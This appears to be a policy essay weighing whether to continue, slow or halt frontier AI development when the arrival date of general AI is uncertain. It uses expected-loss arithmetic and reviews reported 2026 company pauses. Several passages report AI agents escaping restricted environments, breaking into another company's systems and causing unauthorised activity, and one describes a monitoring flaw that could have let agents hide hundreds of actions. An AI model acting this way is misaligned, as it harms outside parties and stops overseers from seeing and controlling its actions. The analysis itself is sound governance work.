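None of these claims requires proof. A 5% chance of general AI may be enough to justify some measures if the outcome could be extinction, although it would not justify the same measures as a 50% chance.

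The hardest claim to defend in the case for halting RL alone is that it would reduce the risk, because companies could keep improving pretrained models and look for other ways to train them. A limit on all large training runs avoids this problem, but it needs worldwide enforcement, which makes its drawbacks and dangers harder to estimate. Someone who accepts every claim except the one about waiting has a reason to prepare for a halt now, but not to begin one yet.

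People who oppose a halt should be able to say which of the claims they reject. Uncertainty about when general AI will arrive is not a reason to reject any of them, and it gives some support to the claim about waiting, because people who cannot predict the date may get very little warning.

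## Choosing between continuing, slowing and halting before the date is known

Governments and AI companies have to decide what to do about AI research before anyone knows when general AI will arrive. They can continue, halt now, or continue but commit to halting if they see a warning sign named in advance, called a trigger. Choosing between these options requires rough estimates of how bad the harm could be, how likely it is, what would be lost by halting, and how good the warning would be.

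### A comparison with invented numbers

Suppose that continuing has a 5% chance of causing a disaster with a loss of 100 units. The 5% could come from a 20% chance that general AI arrives in the period and a 25% chance that it then causes a disaster. A halt causes a loss of 10 units and prevents the disaster completely. The trigger has an 80% chance of giving warning in time if a disaster is coming, and a 10% chance of causing a needless halt if none is.

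Continuing has an expected loss of 0.05 × 100, or 5, and halting now costs 10 whatever happens. With the trigger, if a disaster is coming, the loss is 10 when the warning works and 100 when it doesn't, which averages 28. If no disaster is coming, false alarms cost 0.1 × 10, or 1, on average. The expected loss is therefore

0.05 × (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 100) + 0.95 × 1 = 1.4 + 0.95 = 2.35

The trigger is clearly the best choice here, but halting wins if the disaster is more likely and the warning is worse:

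0.20 × (0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 100) + 0.80 × 1 = 12.8 + 0.8 = 13.6

Halting also wins, though only just, if the original 5% and 80% stay the same and the disaster is ten times as large:

0.05 × (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1,000) + 0.95 × 1 = 10.4 + 0.95 = 11.35

| Chance of disaster | Chance of timely warning | Size of disaster | Continue | Halt now | Continue with a trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 100 | 5 | 10 | **2.35** |
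| 20% | 40% | 100 | 20 | **10** | 13.6 |
| 5% | 80% | 1,000 | 50 | **10** | 11.35 |

The best choice differs between these cases, although nobody has proof in any of them that the disaster will or won't happen. It depends on how bad and how likely the disaster is, the chance of timely warning, and what would be lost by halting. Even a small change in one of these can alter the choice. With the larger disaster, the trigger would beat halting if its chance of giving timely warning rose from 80% to 83%. With a 20% chance of the smaller disaster, the chance of timely warning would need to exceed 60%.

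The assumption that most favours halting is that a halt works completely. Suppose instead that it prevents only half of the harm, perhaps because other countries carry on or companies switch to methods the halt doesn't cover. With a 20% chance of disaster and a 40% chance of warning, halting now and continuing both have an expected loss of 20, and the trigger has the lowest, at 17.6.

A forecast of when general AI will arrive does not show how much a particular policy would change that date. Sarma and colleagues point out that officials who know an event has a 20% chance of happening still know little about whether any particular action would change that chance. They recommend asking forecasters conditional questions, such as how the expected date would move under different policies.

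### Acts that nobody can undo

Averages can also mislead when one option cannot be undone and people expect to learn more. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) analysed this problem for land that developers might permanently spoil.

Imagine a valley that is worth 20 if developed. If it is left wild, it is equally likely to turn out to be worth 0 or 30. The wild valley is worth 15 on average, so a planner who must decide today should develop it. But a planner who can wait until the value is known will develop the valley if it is worth 0 wild and preserve it if it is worth 30. That gives either 20 or 30, an average of 25, so waiting is better as long as the delay loses less than 5 in value. This holds even if the planner is not averse to risk.

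Economists call the benefit of learning here quasi-option value. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment, and credits the idea to both Arrow and Fisher and Claude Henry, who published on it in the same year. The net gain from waiting also depends on what is lost through the delay. If learning is worth 5 and the delay loses 2, the planner gains only 3 by waiting. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) separates the value of learning from this net gain, and anyone arguing for a halt needs the net gain.

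Building a dangerous AI system could be irreversible, like developing a valley. A company that doesn't train a model this year can train it next year, but nobody could undo human extinction. Someone who thinks continuing is slightly better on average could therefore still prefer to wait.

The same reasoning counts against a halt that would be hard to end, because the costs of a policy can also be irreversible, as the OECD notes. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, by members of an interdisciplinary research group, describes a "hardwired pause". Factories would stop making chips that can train leading models and instead make chips that can only run approved ones. Governments would phase out the older chips, and the pause could last a decade or more. Cheating would be difficult, but so would ending the pause, because most of the training equipment would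 be gone. The group suggests keeping some training chips in internationally governed scientific preserves, which would make the pause easier to end.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, argue for a halt until researchers have good reason to believe that progress can resume without catastrophic risk, which they say could take decades. They rate a halt as low-risk for loss of control, misuse and war. But they also give it a medium risk of "bad lock-in", meaning that the world gets permanently stuck with harmful values or conditions, such as a stable global dictatorship.

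Their nearer-term proposal is easier to defend. They want governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt AI development on demand, and they think even people who see no need for a halt today should support it. If the date is uncertain, the switch is worth building because it would make a later halt faster without starting one now. However, an inspection system powerful enough to stop AI development everywhere would carry some of the lock-in risk even if nobody used it.

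### What more research would teach

The planner in the valley learns just by waiting, but people learn much of what they know about AI's dangers by building and testing models. A halt could therefore cut off the information that made waiting worthwhile. Nora Belrose made this argument about alignment research in 2023, and work on containing AI agents now offers a good example. After one of its models gained limited internet access in September 2026, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed. Much weaker agents would probably have missed some of them.

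But the research also creates some of the danger it reveals. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The tests didn't require OpenAI to train a stronger model, and it ran them while it had paused training of its most capable ones. Researchers can therefore still learn a great deal during a halt to training, as long as the halt exempts safety tests on existing models. They would learn much less about problems that appear only in more capable systems.

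The best argument for slowing down, rather than halting or continuing at full speed, is that a pause can give researchers time to raise the chance of warning. With a 20% chance of disaster and a 40% chance of warning, the expected loss is 10 from halting and 13.6 from the trigger. Suppose a short pause adds a loss of 1 but raises the chance of warning to 80%. The trigger's expected loss falls to 6.4, or 7.4 including the pause, which is better than halting. If the pause raises the chance of warning only to 50%, the total is 12.8 and halting is still better. A pause is worth much more if people know what they intend to find out during it.

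### RAND's advice for an unknown date

In their review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues consider the common argument that preparing too early for general AI would do less harm than failing to prepare in time. If general AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, the results could be severe. If it arrives in 2050, early preparation will have left governments with technical staff, evaluation tools and monitoring systems that are useful anyway.

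They reply that early action has harms that are easy to overlook. Regulation can favour large companies over small ones, concentrate power in a few laboratories and hold back defensive uses of AI, and nobody can count the inventions that researchers never pursued. The expected-loss argument can also justify almost any precaution. A one in 10,000 chance of losing a million units is an expected loss of 100, ten times the loss from the halt in the example above, and an advocate of a halt can always imagine a larger disaster. Opponents can use the same argument by imagining that a halt leads to war or tyranny.

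Sarma and colleagues prefer to ask how much each policy depends on the date. Technical expertise in government, the ability to test AI systems, ways of tracking their capabilities and forums for international coordination are worthwhile whether general AI arrives in 2030, in 2050 or through a method nobody has thought of yet. Other policies make sense only for certain dates, such as strict near-term safety requirements, which assume that general AI is close, and waiting to see what happens to jobs, which assumes that it is not. Officials who choose such a policy should state the assumption and plan to review it.

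Under this division, the case for an immediate halt depends heavily on the date, but much of the capacity to carry one out, such as inspectors who understand data centres, would be useful under almost any forecast.

Sarma and colleagues also match policies to different kinds of evidence. Security measures should respond to what a model can do before its release, because a model that can help design a pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists. Support for research should continue whatever the forecasts say. Help for workers can respond to measured effects on jobs and wages, but governments need years to set up the programmes, so they can't wait for mass unemployment.

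Proposed triggers include an AI system that can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Either would require planners to revise assumptions that depend on a late date, but neither would start a halt. The software trigger may be close. METR's November tests reportedly put the best models' time horizon at about a working week, and if that horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach three weeks in about six months. But a model at that horizon would still fail half of the tasks of that length, so people could easily disagree about whether it had met the condition.

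Sarma and colleagues expect such disputes and advise against "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. Thresholds are hard to define in advance, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee. AI has already passed professional examinations and mastered tests meant to last for years, and policy did not change dramatically after any one of these.

This is sensible advice about large responses, but a trigger that commits nobody to act only gives people information. The trigger in the worked example does well because a halt always follows the warning. A reasonable compromise would be to attach a modest automatic step to each trigger, such as a two-week pause and an outside review, and decide afterwards on any longer halt.

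### When the warning comes too late

A trigger works only if someone notices the danger, notices it early enough, and then acts. If these steps have chances of 90%, 80% and 50%, each given the ones before it, the trigger works only 36% of the time. With a 20% chance of a disaster with a loss of 100, the expected loss using the trigger is about 14.3, which is worse than halting now. With a 5% chance, the expected loss is about 4.3, only slightly better than continuing without a trigger.

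A system's actions are harder to detect when it can interfere with monitoring. In October 2026, METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier that year. According to The Straits Times, agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. A trigger for slowing or halting that was based on agents' actions would have missed the hidden ones.

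The warning could also be accurate but come too late to act on. Sarma and colleagues accept that, on the shortest credible forecasts, many of the preparations they recommend may not be ready in time, so they conclude that governments should start now on whatever can be done quickly. Supporters of an immediate halt go further, arguing that if AI could go from helping with research to surpassing every expert within months, there might be no period in which the danger was both obvious and still avoidable. This objection is decisive for someone who gives such a jump a high probability, but for someone who gives it 2%, it is a reason to build better triggers and the means to act on them.

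Whether anyone would act is the easiest part to study, because AI companies made several relevant decisions in 2026.

### A promise withdrawn and three pauses

In February, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the new policy, it would not pause without a significant lead over a competitor. That condition depends on how close Anthropic's rivals are, not on when general AI will arrive or how dangerous Anthropic's own models are.

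The change has a fair defence. If there is a 20% chance of a disaster that would do 100 units of harm, a halt that itself does 10 units of harm is better than continuing only if it prevents more than half of the expected harm, and one company stopping alone might prevent very little. But the decision is strong evidence that a company can abandon a voluntary trigger before it has to act on it.

The pauses later that year followed things that had already gone wrong. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test. Axios reported in August, in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, that OpenAI had paused RL training meant for models it planned to release, for two weeks. Anthropic, which had disclosed breaches by its own models during faulty tests, announced on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its higher-risk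 RL environments for several weeks. (An RL environment is the setting in which a model acts and earns reward.)

After the September incident, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again. It resumed RL training 11 days later, on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

These decisions did not depend on a forecast. Someone who expects general AI in 2080 could support all of them, because a company should stop and make repairs when its software gets into other people's computers. The incidents are also weak evidence about when general AI will arrive. In *Where I stand on RSI*, Nathan Lambert (2026), who writes about AI research, says that going from such incidents to extinction "feels very religious". He is right that the incidents don't imply extinction, but they show that experienced developers failed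 to contain agents they meant to contain, which should raise anyone's estimate of the chance that controls will fail on stronger systems.

### Slowing down because of a forecast

Other calls to slow down in 2026 relied on claims about the speed of progress. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public letter. It says the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and warns of a real risk that capabilities will then grow faster than people can understand or control. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development, but doesn't call for a halt.

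In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September.

Lambert doubts the forecast behind these appeals. He expects AI to help sustain progress as each advance becomes more expensive, rather than set off an explosion. This is because only a narrow part of research can be automated, extra agents bring diminishing returns, and chips and company politics limit how quickly laboratories can build models. He also recalls that the main risks people debated in 2023 and 2024 did not arrive when predicted, and he thinks exaggerated timelines do harm. He admits that the laboratories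 may have seen alarming breakthroughs they haven't published.

His doubts are a stronger argument against a halt than against the letter. Lambert summarises an interview in which John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who supports the letter, expected AI to surpass top experts at all computer-based work in three to four years, and another researcher, Charlie O'Neill, expected it in five to ten. Tools for slowing AI development would be useful in either case, and the later forecast leaves more time to build them properly. One comment published with the letter warns that a bad implementation could make things worse.

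In November, Anthropic took the more expensive step of delaying the pretraining of its next leading model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei wrote that no safety incident had caused the delay, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. Anthropic also began waiting 14 days after training each new model before using it to research the capabilities of the next.

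The delay will probably have a modest effect. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, six weeks is about two-fifths of a doubling, so a complete stop of that length would leave models' horizons about 23% shorter than they would otherwise be. Anthropic's stop is only partial. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continues and will make up some of the lost time, though Anthropic may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on security by January. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that Amodei presents these measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

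Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls the standard that Anthropic wants others to match "woefully inadequate". He also objects that by racing towards superintelligence, Anthropic encourages its rivals to do the same. This is a serious drawback of Amodei's strategy, and Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field. But the delay shows that a company will sometimes slow down without an accident forcing it to, which February's decision had made harder to believe.

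### Who decides when to restart

Amodei does not think voluntary action is enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposes a law but rejects a complete stop or pause in AI development as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. According to Diario TI, the law would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors, except for safety work. Regulators could also block training or use of a model that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

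A law would make it much harder for a company to drop its trigger when a competitor catches up. But the essay gives no values for the thresholds, and until an agency sets them, companies and regulators can disagree about whether a model has passed. OpenAI's leaders responded within hours, suggesting instead flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become. Those limits would be at least as hard to measure.

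The law would also need conditions for resuming work. In October, OpenAI decided for itself that its repairs were good enough to restart training, and Anthropic will judge its own progress in January. Both companies lose money while they wait. OpenAI told METR and Redwood Research that it had fixed every weakness they found that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that neither organisation had verified this. Amodei's proposed law would require leading companies to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and those evaluators could check such repairs before training restarts.
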